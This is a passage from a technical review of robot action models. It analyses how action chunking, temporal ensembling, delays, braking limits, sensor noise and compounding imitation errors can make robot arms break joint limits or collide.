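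Not averaging motions can also cause problems. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports that flow-matching policies may switch between plausible but incompatible motions from one chunk to the next, which makes the robot oscillate and fail. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), later methods avoid a plain average. Bidirectional Decoding samples several predictions and selects one, while Real-Time Chunking generates each new chunk to continue the previous one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), which introduced Real-Time Chunking, reports that temporal ensembling lowers acceleration but produces poor actions.

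Ensembling has mixed effects on task success. Zhao and colleagues found that it improved ACT by 3.3% but hurt VINN, a method that retrieves recorded actions. They suspect that averaging mainly removes modelling errors, which retrieved actions do not have. When Kang switched ensembling on for fixed ACT checkpoints, success on a cube-transfer task rose by 15.6 points without the encoder and fell by 3.6 points with it, though the direction of the second change varied between training runs. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports that a version that gives similar predictions more weight helped slightly on short tasks but lowered the success of the VLA π0.5 on long LIBERO tasks from 95.4% to 90.6%. The paper's explanation is that smoothing helps a noisy policy but pulls a precise one away from its current best plan.

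### Would a median be safer?

A single bad prediction can move a mean by any amount. With eight equally weighted predictions, one that is off by 80 cm moves the command by 10 cm. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) replaced the weighted mean with the median of each coordinate and deliberately corrupted some of the camera inputs. In 53,704 steps where fewer than half of the predictions came from corrupted inputs, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the mean left it in 81–93% of the steps.

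When two of every seven predictions came from blank camera frames, success on a simulated task with a can fell from 100% to 51% with the mean of the predictions and to 69% with the median.

If the predictions are joint angles and the clean ones respect the joint limits, any target within their range does too, but it can still cause a collision. When some clean predictions pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the obstacle lies inside the range, and a coordinate-wise median can land on it, as in the example of the three demonstrators above. Jiang also tested the medoid, which is the existing prediction closest to the others. A medoid cannot be a newly constructed midpoint between two plans, although it can still jump from one plan to another between steps. Its success rate was slightly higher than the median's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

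On clean inputs, taking the mean of overlapping predictions gave the same success rate as taking their median in five of Jiang's eight configurations, and the rates differed by at most 7 percentage points in the other three. The predictions in these tasks probably rarely disagreed enough for the choice between mean and median to matter.

### Few experiments measure the damage

The studies of temporal ensembling above report task success but do not count collisions or joint-limit violations caused by averaging. Datres and colleagues come closest to measuring unsafe blends. They built four two-dimensional navigation tasks with several valid routes around obstacles, in which a policy received one image and output the whole path. The regression policy produced an invalid average path on all four tasks and never succeeded.

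The same study also examined a flow-matching policy by interpolating between noise inputs that led to different routes. On two tasks, almost none of the resulting paths were invalid, and the policy succeeded in 99% and 100% of runs. On the other two, 46% and 55% of the resulting paths were invalid, and success fell to 47% and 41%. The policy's output switched more sharply between routes on the first two tasks. The invalid-path percentages cover only the interpolation between two routes, so they don't measure how often the policy produces invalid paths in normal use.

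In a test on a surgical robot, the demonstrations contained two ways to grasp a piece of tissue. The regression policy averaged them and never succeeded. A latent-code policy that had learned only one of the two grasps succeeded in 85% of trials.

Standard benchmarks rarely offer such a choice, according to Datres and colleagues, who estimate that LIBERO has 1.01 to 1.03 distinct demonstrated motions per situation, compared with up to 2.27 for the tissue task. They add that an average of two motions can be valid by luck, so a successful run does not show that the policy kept the two separate.

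## Why can an action that resembles the demonstrations be dynamically unsafe?

Suppose a demonstrator moves the gripper towards a wall at 0.2 m/s and commands a stop when it is 3 cm away. Braking at 2 m/s², the gripper travels another 1 cm before stopping. A robot action model then outputs the same command at the same place, so its error relative to the demonstration is zero. But the gripper is now moving at 0.5 m/s, so it needs 6.25 cm to stop and hits the wall.

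An action that closely matches a demonstrated one can still be unsafe, because safety also depends on the arm's speed, the mass it carries, friction, and the delay since the last observation. The model may not observe any of these. RT-2 and OpenVLA, for example, receive a single camera image, which shows where the arm is but not how fast it is moving.

This does little harm as long as the robot moves at the demonstrators' pace, because the arm's position then largely determines its speed, but the pace can change. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a Franka Panda controlled by the VLA π0.5 had to pick cubes from a moving conveyor belt. On the fast belt, one version of the system succeeded in 13% of 15 trials at 20 commands per second and in 93% at 30, because the robot finished each chunk before the cube had moved far.

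The faster setting sends the same kind of chunk to the robot, so comparing its chunks with the demonstrated ones would show no difference. But if the arm follows a path 1.5 times as fast, its accelerations and braking distances grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. A motion that required 10 rad/s² at joint 1 now requires 22.5, which is above the Panda's limit of 15. Li and colleagues measured task success and did not count limit violations.

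### How far the arm travels before it stops

If the arm moves at speed v, starts braking after a delay T, and then slows at a constant rate b, it travels

d_stop = vT + v²/(2b).

An arm moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² travels 6.25 cm before it stops. A 100 ms delay between the camera image and the first braking command adds 5 cm, for a total of 11.25 cm. A clearance of 8 cm is therefore already too small, even though the arm has touched nothing. Even with full braking after the delay, the arm would hit the obstacle at 0.36 m/s.

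| Speed | Braking alone | With a 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 1.6 cm | 4.1 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 6.25 cm | 11.25 cm |
| 0.75 m/s | 14.1 cm | 21.6 cm |
| 1 m/s | 25 cm | 35 cm |

With 8 cm of clearance and this delay, the arm can approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the operator requires a 2 cm collision margin, the maximum falls to 0.33 m/s.

A joint can travel farther during the delay between observation and braking than during the braking itself. Joint 1 of the Panda needs 0.158 rad to stop from its full speed of 2.175 rad/s. During a 100 ms delay it turns another 0.218 rad, so it needs 0.375 rad in all, or 21.5°. To stop joint 1 before its limit of 2.8973 rad, the model must therefore act on an observation made when the joint was at 2.52 rad or less. Joint 2 has the same top speed but can brake only half as hard, so it needs 30.5° including the delay.

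A heavier load lengthens the braking distance. Suppose the moving parts behave like a 4 kg mass and the motors, braking as hard as they can, slow them at 2 m/s². If the gripper picks up a 2 kg object, the maximum deceleration falls to 1.33 m/s², and the braking distance at 0.5 m/s grows from 6.25 to 9.4 cm. A full carton and an empty one may look identical in the camera image.

Friction can limit braking too. If the robot carries a cup on a tray with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the cup slides when the tray slows by more than about 1 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 12.7 cm, so the robot cannot stop before an obstacle 10 cm away without making the cup slide.

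In the wall-pushing scene described earlier, Thorpe and colleagues also tested a planner that does not account for mass, friction or torque limits. It used V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts future images in compressed form, to select the push whose predicted result looked most like the goal. When the researchers ran its choices in a physics simulator, a push high on the wall had roughly the right form but did not reliably produce the reference outcome. The planner also did not account for the greater force a concrete wall would require. V-JEPA 2 is a world model rather than a robot action model, so the test is only indirect evidence about VLAs.

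### States from which no command helps

An arm can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. To describe such cases, the state x has to include velocity as well as position: x = (q, q̇). Let X be the set of states that break no hard constraint at this moment, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows when the robot executes command u in state x. A set C inside X is control-invariant if

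for every x in C, there is a permitted command u with F(x, u) in C.

The viability kernel is the largest set of states that satisfy the constraints and in which a robot can stay indefinitely if it chooses the right commands. If a state satisfies the constraints but is outside the kernel, every sequence of permitted commands eventually leads to a violation. Soh and Lim's safe action set may still contain actions in that state, because the next step can satisfy the constraints even when a later violation is unavoidable.

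For a single joint, the braking bound given earlier, q + q̇²/(2q̈_max) ≤ q_max, gives the upper edge of the kernel. A gripper heading straight for a wall that it can avoid only by stopping needs a clearance of at least d_min + v²/(2b), plus vT if there is a delay of T.

*VBOC* (2023) proves that, for robot arms, if the kernel contains the state (q, q̇), it also contains (q, αq̇) for every α between 0 and 1. From the slower state, the arm can follow the same path at a lower speed. The required torques lie between those of the original motion and those that hold the arm still against gravity, so they are also within the limits. Slowing down is therefore safe with respect to fixed limits on position, velocity and torque. It may not be safe if the arm has to get out of the way of an approaching cart.

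The kernel of a whole arm rarely has a simple formula because each joint's braking ability depends on the arm's posture, the load and the other joints. *VRA* (2026) notes that methods designed to keep a joint inside its kernel often assume a constant acceleration limit, although the acceleration a real motor can deliver depends on its voltage. If the true limit is lower than the assumed one, the calculated kernel includes states from which the joint cannot stop in time.

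### Why a one-step check comes too late

Suppose joint 1 of the Panda is at 2.70 rad and moving towards its limit at 2 rad/s. The model sends a command every 50 ms, and a safety check tests only whether the next position is within the joint's limits. At constant speed, the next position is 2.80 rad, so the command passes.

But the joint needs 0.133 rad to stop from 2 rad/s. If it had braked at 2.70 rad, it would have stopped at 2.833 rad. The command that took it on to 2.80 rad passed the check, but from there the joint can no longer stop in time. Even at maximum braking, it reaches 2.881 rad after another 50 ms, which is still within the limit, and then crosses the limit at about 1 rad/s.

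One remedy is to apply the braking bound to the state after the step, as *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) does. At 2.80 rad the bound allows at most 1.71 rad/s, so the command in the example violates it. To satisfy the bound, the joint must decelerate at 4.8 rad/s² or more during the first step. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) follows the same principle by defining the highest safe acceleration as the one that brings the joint to its limit with zero velocity.

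For collisions, the check has to cover the whole braking motion. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) simulates the next time interval and then a braking trajectory to a standstill, and checks both for violations. This check can be too strict, because it rejects states from which the arm could swerve around an obstacle but could not stop before hitting it. Control barrier functions, discussed later, express a similar requirement as a bound on the command.

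### What happens while a chunk runs

A model that outputs action chunks adds a delay of its own. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives typical values of 50–300 ms for a VLA to compute a chunk and 0.5–2 s for the chunk's length. While the robot executes the actions it takes from a chunk, the model cannot use new observations to change them. If something disturbs the arm during this time, only the joint controllers respond, and they track the commanded positions whether or not that is appropriate. If a person blocks the arm, for example, the target keeps moving away from the actual joint angle and the controller pushes harder.

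In *FASTER* (a method unrelated to the tokenizer FASTer), Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive how long the robot takes to react to a sudden event. Let I be the time the model takes to return an action chunk and E the time the robot spends executing it. In synchronous execution, the robot stops while the model computes, and the reaction time is between I and 2I + E. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot moves, and the reaction time is between I and I + E. The reaction is slowest when the event happens just after the model has received an image.

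For π0.5, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* reports a computing time of 76 ms and a network delay of 10–20 ms, so I is about 90 ms. In the standard synchronous setup, the robot executes 25 commands of 20 ms each. At 0.5 m/s, this gives:

| Execution | Average reaction time | Longest reaction time | Longest distance before reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 25 commands | 385 ms | 680 ms | 25 cm |
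| Asynchronous, 25 commands | 340 ms | 590 ms | 29.5 cm |
| Asynchronous, 5 commands | 140 ms | 190 ms | 9.5 cm |

With 25 commands, asynchronous execution shortens the reaction time but increases the distance the arm travels, because the arm keeps moving while the model computes. Braking adds as much as 6.25 cm in the asynchronous cases. The figures also depend on the new chunk beginning with the right response.

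During this blind period, a robot can keep executing outdated commands. In *REACT* (2026), a version of π0.5 that executed all 50 commands of each chunk kept pouring rice after the level had passed the target mark. In *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026), a robot failed to grasp a bowl and carried on with the rest of its 64-command chunk. The paper adds a verifier that checks new images and discards the remaining commands when they no longer fit the scene. *When to Switch* (2026) makes longer chunks more reliable but warns that they leave a robot fewer chances to react to events such as a person entering the workspace. It calls for monitoring and collision checks.

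Shorter chunks do not always help. One π0.5 checkpoint that Li and colleagues tested barely moved the robot during the first few commands of each chunk. When it replanned early, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start and the robot never got past it. Li and colleagues also tried timing replanning by how much the model's sampled chunks differed, but this never beat the best fixed length. The samples can be very similar even when an object is about to move away, so low uncertainty does not mean that the old plan is still valid.

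### What happens at the join between chunks

The step from one chunk to the next can exceed the robot's limits even if each chunk is smooth and stays within them. Suppose an old chunk holds joint 1 of the Panda at 1.00 rad and the new chunk starts at 1.05 rad. Both angles are far from the joint's position limits, but to reach the new target within 20 ms, the joint would have to average 2.5 rad/s, which exceeds its velocity limit of 2.175 rad/s. Accelerating from rest to 2.5 rad/s in the same 20 ms would require 125 rad/s², more than eight times the joint's acceleration limit.

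Jumps between action chunks occur because the model computes the new chunk from an old observation and nothing forces that chunk to match the plan in progress. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* illustrates this with an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. The new chunk arrives seven steps late, when the arm is already moving over the obstacle. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) notes that the delay is especially long for diffusion and flow models because they generate actions in many steps.

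Waiting for the next chunk is also risky. According to *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026), a synchronous robot either idles between chunks or repeats its last command. Repeating an absolute joint target holds the arm in place, but repeating a 1 cm offset five times moves the gripper another 5 cm.

Real-Time Chunking, the method for joining chunks, fills in a new chunk the way an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. It freezes the commands that the robot will execute while the model computes, then generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. At each denoising step, it pulls the new chunk towards the old one where they overlap. The pull is strongest for the frozen commands and fades to zero beyond the end of the old chunk, so later commands can respond to the new camera image.

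The new method was tested with π0.5 on six tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable. With added delays of 100 and 200 ms, the robot completed its tasks at the same rate as before. When overlapping chunks were averaged instead, the robot oscillated so strongly at both delays that its protective stop triggered. The new method takes longer to compute each chunk, 97 ms compared with 76 ms.

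Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed this extra computation by simulating the delay during training, so the model learns to continue from commands the robot has already committed to. In tests with the newer π0.6 on box building and espresso making, their method matched the original's task performance and speed.

Li and colleagues also found that continuity mattered more than low latency. ABPolicy, which predicts smooth curves and fits each new curve to the previous one, did best on the conveyor task, and Real-Time Chunking matched FASTER even though FASTER delivers its first commands sooner. These comparisons used 15–20 trials per setting on real robots.

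A robot can still react slowly to an obstacle when its action chunks join smoothly. With the largest added delay, Real-Time Chunking freezes about 16 commands, or 320 ms of motion. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 16 cm on those commands, even if the latest image shows an obstacle directly ahead. The method also pulls the commands that follow towards the old chunk, so they can retain some of the old plan. The experiments measured task progress and speed, so they do not show how often this leads to a collision.

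### PhysVLA and the limits of smoothing

PhysVLA, a run-time corrector for existing VLAs, addresses two failure patterns that Chandra and colleagues saw in every model they examined. In the first, the robot moves sideways at the moment of contact, even when the gripper is not over the object, and closes the gripper too early or on nothing. In the second, it approaches the placement point at almost full speed and overshoots. In both cases, each command can be ordinary on its own but wrong for that phase of the task.

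The researchers first tried smoothing the commands with a moving average on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks with a Panda arm. OpenVLA's stability score, which is higher when the motion has less jerk, rose from 20.1% to 36.2%, but its success rate fell from 36% to 28%. They attribute the lower success rate to the filter flattening the quick corrections that the robot needs during contact.

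Smoothing can also delay a stop and so increase the clearance the arm needs. If each command takes 85% of its value from the previous one, as the filter's setting of 0.85 suggests, the arm keeps moving after the model outputs zero. At 20 commands per second and a starting speed of 0.5 m/s, it travels another 14 cm, more than twice the distance it would need to brake at 2 m/s².

PhysVLA instead applies different corrections in different phases. It reads the positions of the gripper, bowl and plate from the simulator and uses fixed rules to identify the phase:

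- While the gripper is at least 6 cm from the bowl horizontally, it may not close.
- Once it is within 6 cm, the corrector steers it towards a computed grasp point.
- After the bowl has left the table, the corrector adds a slight upward motion and smooths the path.
- Near the plate, it scales the motion down as the distance shrinks.

A second branch checks the proposed action against the arm's equations of motion,

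r = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) − τ.

The first three terms are the torques needed to accelerate the arm, counter the forces that arise from its motion, and hold it against gravity. τ is the torque the motors supply. If the size of the mismatch r exceeds 0.05 Nm, this branch adjusts the correction, giving more weight to joints with less inertia. The robot then executes 95% of the VLA's action plus 5% of the corrected one. The whole process takes less than 1 ms per step.

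Chandra and colleagues reported that PhysVLA raised OpenVLA's success rate from 36% to 53% and that of its chunked successor, OpenVLA-OFT, from 92% to 95%. Each condition consisted of 50 episodes, five on each of ten tasks, all with the same random seed. The 53% and 95% figures can't be success rates over 50 episodes, because they would require 26.5 and 47.5 successes.

A later version by largely the same team, Chandra, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *ActionGround*, reports much smaller gains from the phase rules:

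| Model | Unmodified | Smoothing | PhysVLA | ActionGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36% | 28% | 53% | 38% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Force-VLA | 40% | 36% | 53% | 44% |
| Generalist-VLA | 36% | 26% | 50% | 42% |

For OpenVLA, the gain is now one more success in 50 episodes. The first version reported that no task got worse, but in the second, OpenVLA's success on two tasks fell from 100% to 60%. Applying the dynamics correction only above a threshold was also not consistently better than applying it at every step. PhysVLA reported an improvement from 45% to 95% in 20 trials per condition on a real arm, while ActionGround presents its real-arm test only as a qualitative demonstration.

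The smoothing results are the same in both versions. OpenVLA's drop from 18 to 14 successes could easily be due to chance. Success also fell for Force-VLA and Generalist-VLA, which makes the pattern more credible, but both are built on OpenVLA's weights, so their results don't independently confirm it.

Even if the smaller gains are real, a 5% correction cannot enforce a limit. If the VLA commands a 2 cm step towards a wall and the corrector outputs no movement, the gripper still moves 1.9 cm. Near the plate, where the corrector might output half the commanded speed, the robot still moves at 97.5% of it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% cap is too small for tasks that require sub-centimetre precision. The corrector also needs an accurate model of the arm and must be given the objects' positions. On two tasks where the view of the target was blocked, all three single-step models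 failed every time.

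## How do sensor noise and disturbances cause violations?

PhysVLA reads exact object positions from the simulator. A real robot relies on camera images and joint readings, both of which contain errors, and people or objects can push the arm off its path.

One sensing error can affect the command, the robot's next state and the next image. Suppose the gripper should pass to the left of a post with 3 cm of clearance, but glare on the lens makes the post appear 1 cm further to the right than it is. Most robot action models don't explicitly compute the post's position, but the image still affects the network's internal representation of the scene, so the command steers the gripper 1 cm too close. This leaves 2 cm of clearance, and the next image shows the gripper nearer to the post than in the demonstrations. The model steers back if it handles this view well, but if the training data contained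 nothing like it, the next command may be worse than the first and increase the error.

### A 3 cm clearance with noise

Suppose such errors give the actual clearance a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 3 cm and a standard deviation of σ cm. The probability of contact at a given step is then Φ(−3/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| σ | Contact at one step | Contact within 20 independent steps | Clearance below 2 cm at one step |
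|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.13% | 2.7% | 16% |
| 1.5 cm | 2.3% | 37% | 25% |
| 2 cm | 6.7% | 75% | 31% |

Doubling the noise from 1 to 2 cm makes contact fifty times as likely. To bring the contact probability back to 0.13%, the mean clearance would also have to double, to 6 cm. With a collision margin of 2 cm, violations would be frequent even at the lowest noise level (last column).

At 20 commands per second, twenty steps take one second, about as long as a gripper might spend beside a post. The third column assumes an independent error at every step. If the error stays the same for the whole pass, the probability of contact is the one-step figure, 0.13% or 6.7%. Real errors fall between these two cases. Sensors also produce occasional large errors, which are more frequent than a Gaussian predicts.

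### Random noise shrinks in the loop, but a calibration error does not

The σ in the table describes where the arm actually is, which is not the same as the error of the sensor. Let xₜ be the gripper's sideways deviation from its intended path and nₜ the error in the reading. If the policy corrects a fraction k of the deviation it measures, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k(xₜ + nₜ).

If reading errors are independent with standard deviation s, and the policy corrects a fraction k of the measured deviation at each step, the actual deviation settles to a standard deviation of s√(k/(2 − k)). At k = 0.2, this is a third of s because successive errors partly cancel. It equals s at k = 1 and rises to about 1.7s at k = 1.5, where the policy overcorrects by half.

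A calibration error is the same at every step, so it does not average out. If every reading is off by b, the deviation settles at −b for any k between 0 and 2. A constant deviation of 1 cm towards the post lowers the mean clearance from 3 to 2 cm. With σ at 1 cm, the probability of contact at a given step rises 17-fold, from 0.13% to 2.3%.

A camera knocked 1° out of alignment can easily cause an error of this size, since it shifts the apparent position of a point 1 m away by 1.7 cm. The shift does less harm if the gripper and the post appear in the same image and the model uses the gap between them to guide the gripper. Some error can remain, though, because the model learned how movements change the image with the camera in its old position.

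Joint sensors also need calibration. Suppose joint 1 of the Panda is at 2.89 rad, but its sensor reads 2.88 rad. A command of +0.015 rad appears to end at 2.895 rad, just inside the limit of 2.8973 rad, but the joint actually ends at 2.905 rad, outside the limit. A safety filter that uses the same reading would allow the command.

### Delay, occlusion and pushes

A delayed reading may accurately describe an earlier moment. Unlike calibration error, the error from this delay grows with the arm's speed and disappears when the arm is still.

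Delay also makes corrections late. If the policy responds to the deviation from d steps ago, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k xₜ₋d, the deviation dies out only for

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)).

At 20 commands per second, a 100 ms delay lasts two steps, and a policy can correct at most 62% of the deviation per step and remain stable. With a 200 ms delay, the maximum is 35%. A policy that corrects half the deviation at each step is therefore stable with the shorter delay, but with the longer one the robot oscillates with growing amplitude.

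Occlusion removes information altogether, so averaging more images of the same blocked view does not help. If a person's hand hides the post from the camera, the model's prediction can only reflect what demonstrators did in scenes that looked the same. Suppose 90% of those scenes had no obstacle in the hidden area. Likelihood training then puts about 90% of the probability on the straight path, and in the scenes with an obstacle there, the robot hits it about 90% of the time.

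A physical push moves the arm even if every sensor is working perfectly. If the joint controller holds the gripper like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a 20 N push moves it 2 cm and leaves 1 cm of clearance. If the commands are absolute targets, the controller pulls the gripper back to the planned path after the push ends, but if they are offsets that software adds to the latest measured position, the gripper stays 2 cm to the side of that path for the rest of the chunk, until the model predicts again.

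### How one mistake leads to others

A policy learns from the states that demonstrators visited, but at run time its own commands affect which states it visits. Researchers call this difference between training and run-time states covariate shift. When the policy is less accurate in the new states, its errors compound by taking the robot further from the demonstrated states.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

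J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. π* is the demonstrator's policy, and ε is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in a state the demonstrator visited. If the cost is 1 at each step where the robot breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, J is the expected number of steps in violation.

To see where the square comes from, suppose the policy has the same probability ε of making its first mistake at each of T steps, and that every step from that mistake onward adds 1 to the loss. A first mistake at step 1 adds T, one at step 2 adds T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most T²ε.

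For 500 steps and ε = 0.01%, the bound allows 25 steps in violation. If no mistake made later ones more likely, the expected number would be 0.05. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite a problem that comes close to it. In that problem, a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction, and their formula gives about 12 mistakes for the same error rate and length.

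How much a policy's mistakes add to the total cost depends largely on whether they can be undone. Suppose one wrong action, followed by the demonstrator's own behaviour, adds at most u. If ε is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself, the excess cost over T steps is at most uTε. With u = 5, this bound is 0.25 steps in the example.

Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger algorithm to lower that error rate. The policy runs, the demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the developers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. A robot arm that collects data this way has to make some of its mistakes near real obstacles.

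### Continuous actions can make it much worse

The early bound counts any inexact prediction as an error, which suits button presses but not joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that estimates a continuous function from n noise-free samples. Its average error can fall to about 1/n, but it almost never predicts the exact value, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless.

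They raise the same objection to the theorem by Foster and colleagues described earlier. That theorem relies on the Hellinger distance, which for deterministic policies with continuous actions reaches its maximum even when the policy's and the demonstrator's commands differ only slightly.

Simchowitz and colleagues then prove that errors can grow exponentially in a setting that looks harmless. They assume that

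- the demonstrator is deterministic and responds smoothly to changes in the state
- disturbances die out exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it
- the learner has only the demonstrations and does not know how the system responds to commands
- the learned policy uses only the current state, its average command varies smoothly, and any noise that it adds has the same distribution in every state.

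Under these conditions, for some tasks, any learning method has an execution error of at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrations, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131. This lower bound stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one version of the example, the demonstrators move along only one axis. If the policy matches the demonstrations, each step multiplies a deviation along the other axis by 1.2 + a in the first system and by a − 0.95 in the second, where a is the strength of the policy's response to that deviation. The first demonstrator uses a = −1.2 and the second a = 0.95, so each cancels the deviation in one step. The recordings do not show which system the robot is in, and no single value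 of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, lets the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in either system. At that rate, a 1 mm error uses up 3 cm of clearance in 48 steps.

In simulations of a system like this, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in execution rose. Even random commands produced less error in the long run than any of the learned policies, because the system is stable on its own. A diffusion policy did better than plain regression, and executing its commands in chunks improved it further.

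Errors can grow even faster if the system is unstable without active control. On some tasks, the error can then double at every step, again up to a ceiling, for any method that learns from demonstrations alone and any kind of policy. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error bound for plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's control is stable.

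These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they do not estimate how often a trained VLA encounters one. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in the walking-robot test mentioned earlier.

### What chunks and noisy demonstrations change

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) proves that action chunks can stop the growth of errors if the system is stable while it executes a fixed series of commands. An arm usually meets this condition when a joint controller pulls it towards target positions.

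Chunking helps because a policy can amplify its own errors when it reacts to them, and a chunk gives those errors time to shrink first. Suppose a deviation shrinks to 80% of its size at each step while the arm follows fixed targets, and the policy's reaction at the start of each chunk can multiply it by up to five. With one-step chunks, the deviation can grow fourfold per chunk (0.8 × 5). With eight-step chunks, it shrinks by at least 16% per chunk, since 0.8⁸ × 5 = 0.84. Under the paper's assumptions, the total execution error is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

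The guarantee depends on how many commands the robot executes between observations, so predicting a long chunk and executing only its first command does not provide it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated tool-hanging task, where policies succeeded much more often when they executed slightly longer chunks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without a stabilising controller, chunking ruined performance.

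Under the guarantee, the robot stays close to what the demonstrator would have done from the same starting point. This does not help if an obstacle moves mid-chunk, and longer chunks extend the blind period.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to each command as the robot executes it, but recording the command that the demonstrator intended. The recordings then contain small deviations and the right response to each. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest, so the recordings automatically cover those directions.

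Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones had catastrophic results on HalfCheetah. Some demonstrations should also stay free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the normal path and the policy has to learn that path accurately too. With an even mix of noisy and noise-free demonstrations, the bound on execution error grows in proportion to the task's length instead of exponentially. In simulation, the method performed about as well as DAgger and needed only one round of data collection.

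The demonstrators in these tests were trained policies, whose intended command was available in any state. A person with a joystick reacts late and may start to counteract the noise. The theory also assumes that the system responds smoothly, which is not true when a gripper hits a table. The noise also reduces clearance during data collection. If it raises the standard deviation of the demonstrator's path from 1 to 2 cm beside a post, contacts become fifty times as likely, as in the table above. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

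### What perturbation tests count

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's long tasks. They ran five tasks 20 times each and changed only the camera image, not the objects, physics or starting states. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

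A drop of 40 points in 100 runs is too large to be due to chance, although all the runs used one random seed. The reported absence of failures in 100 episodes with altered colours is harder to accept, because the same model failed 43 times on unaltered images.

Mahato and Ren also looked for warning signs before the failures. They measured how much the model's commands changed when the image was shifted slightly, but this identified the last steps before a failure no better than chance, scoring 0.496 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The commands can therefore be consistent while the robot is heading for a failure. A classifier that read the network's internal activations scored 0.972 on occluded images but only 0.689 on shifted images. It also raised 3.32 warnings per episode on unaltered images.

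The 57% and 17% are task success rates, so they do not measure how many limits the robot broke. An arm can fail the task without touching anything, for example by freezing when its view is blocked, and it can knock over a glass and still complete the task. Violations could have risen by more than 40 points, by less, or not at all. Jiang's tests with blank camera frames, described earlier, have the same limitation.

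Wei and colleagues counted close approaches in their tests with a moved obstacle. But they changed the scene and not the sensors, so their results do not show how much a given amount of camera noise reduces clearance.

Interference can also be deliberate. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen et al., AAAI 2026) studies attackers who disturb a robot's cameras and microphones from outside, without access to its software. The researchers simulated eight kinds of interference at three strengths, tested four VLAs on four LIBERO task suites, and checked the results on a real Franka Panda. The tests exposed significant weaknesses, which varied with the model, the task and the kind of interference. The paper lists collisions and dropped objects as possible consequences, but defines the attacker's aim as making the task fail.

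### Does training on perturbed data restore robustness?

Developers can add noise, shifted views and blocked areas to the training images. Lu and colleagues first trained a model on clean data, then mixed in a proportion of data disturbed by their simulated interference. They report that the model became robust to such disturbances, including unfamiliar ones, and performed as well as before on clean images.

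This is plausible when the disturbed image still contains the information the robot needs. The post is still visible after a change of colour or a small camera shift, and a model may fail only because its training data contained no similar images. More varied training images address this problem.

They can do much less about information that the sensor has lost. Suppose the post's position varies across the training scenes with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and each reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A model that minimises squared error on these readings learns to multiply the post's measured distance from its average position by 5²/(5² + 2²) ≈ 0.86. This is the best possible use of a single reading, but it reduces the standard deviation of the error only from 2 to 1.86 cm. With a mean clearance of 3 cm, the probability of contact falls from 6.7% to 5.3%.

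The same training can make contact more likely in unusual scenes. If the post stands 10 cm from its average position, the model places it 1.4 cm too close to that average. A gripper passing the post on the side farther from the average position then has a 17% chance of touching it, compared with 6.7% if the model used the sensor reading unadjusted.

Combining several independent readings works better. With four, the noise halves to 1 cm, which nearly restores the original 0.13%. But OpenVLA and RT-2 use a single image, and waiting for three more would add delay.

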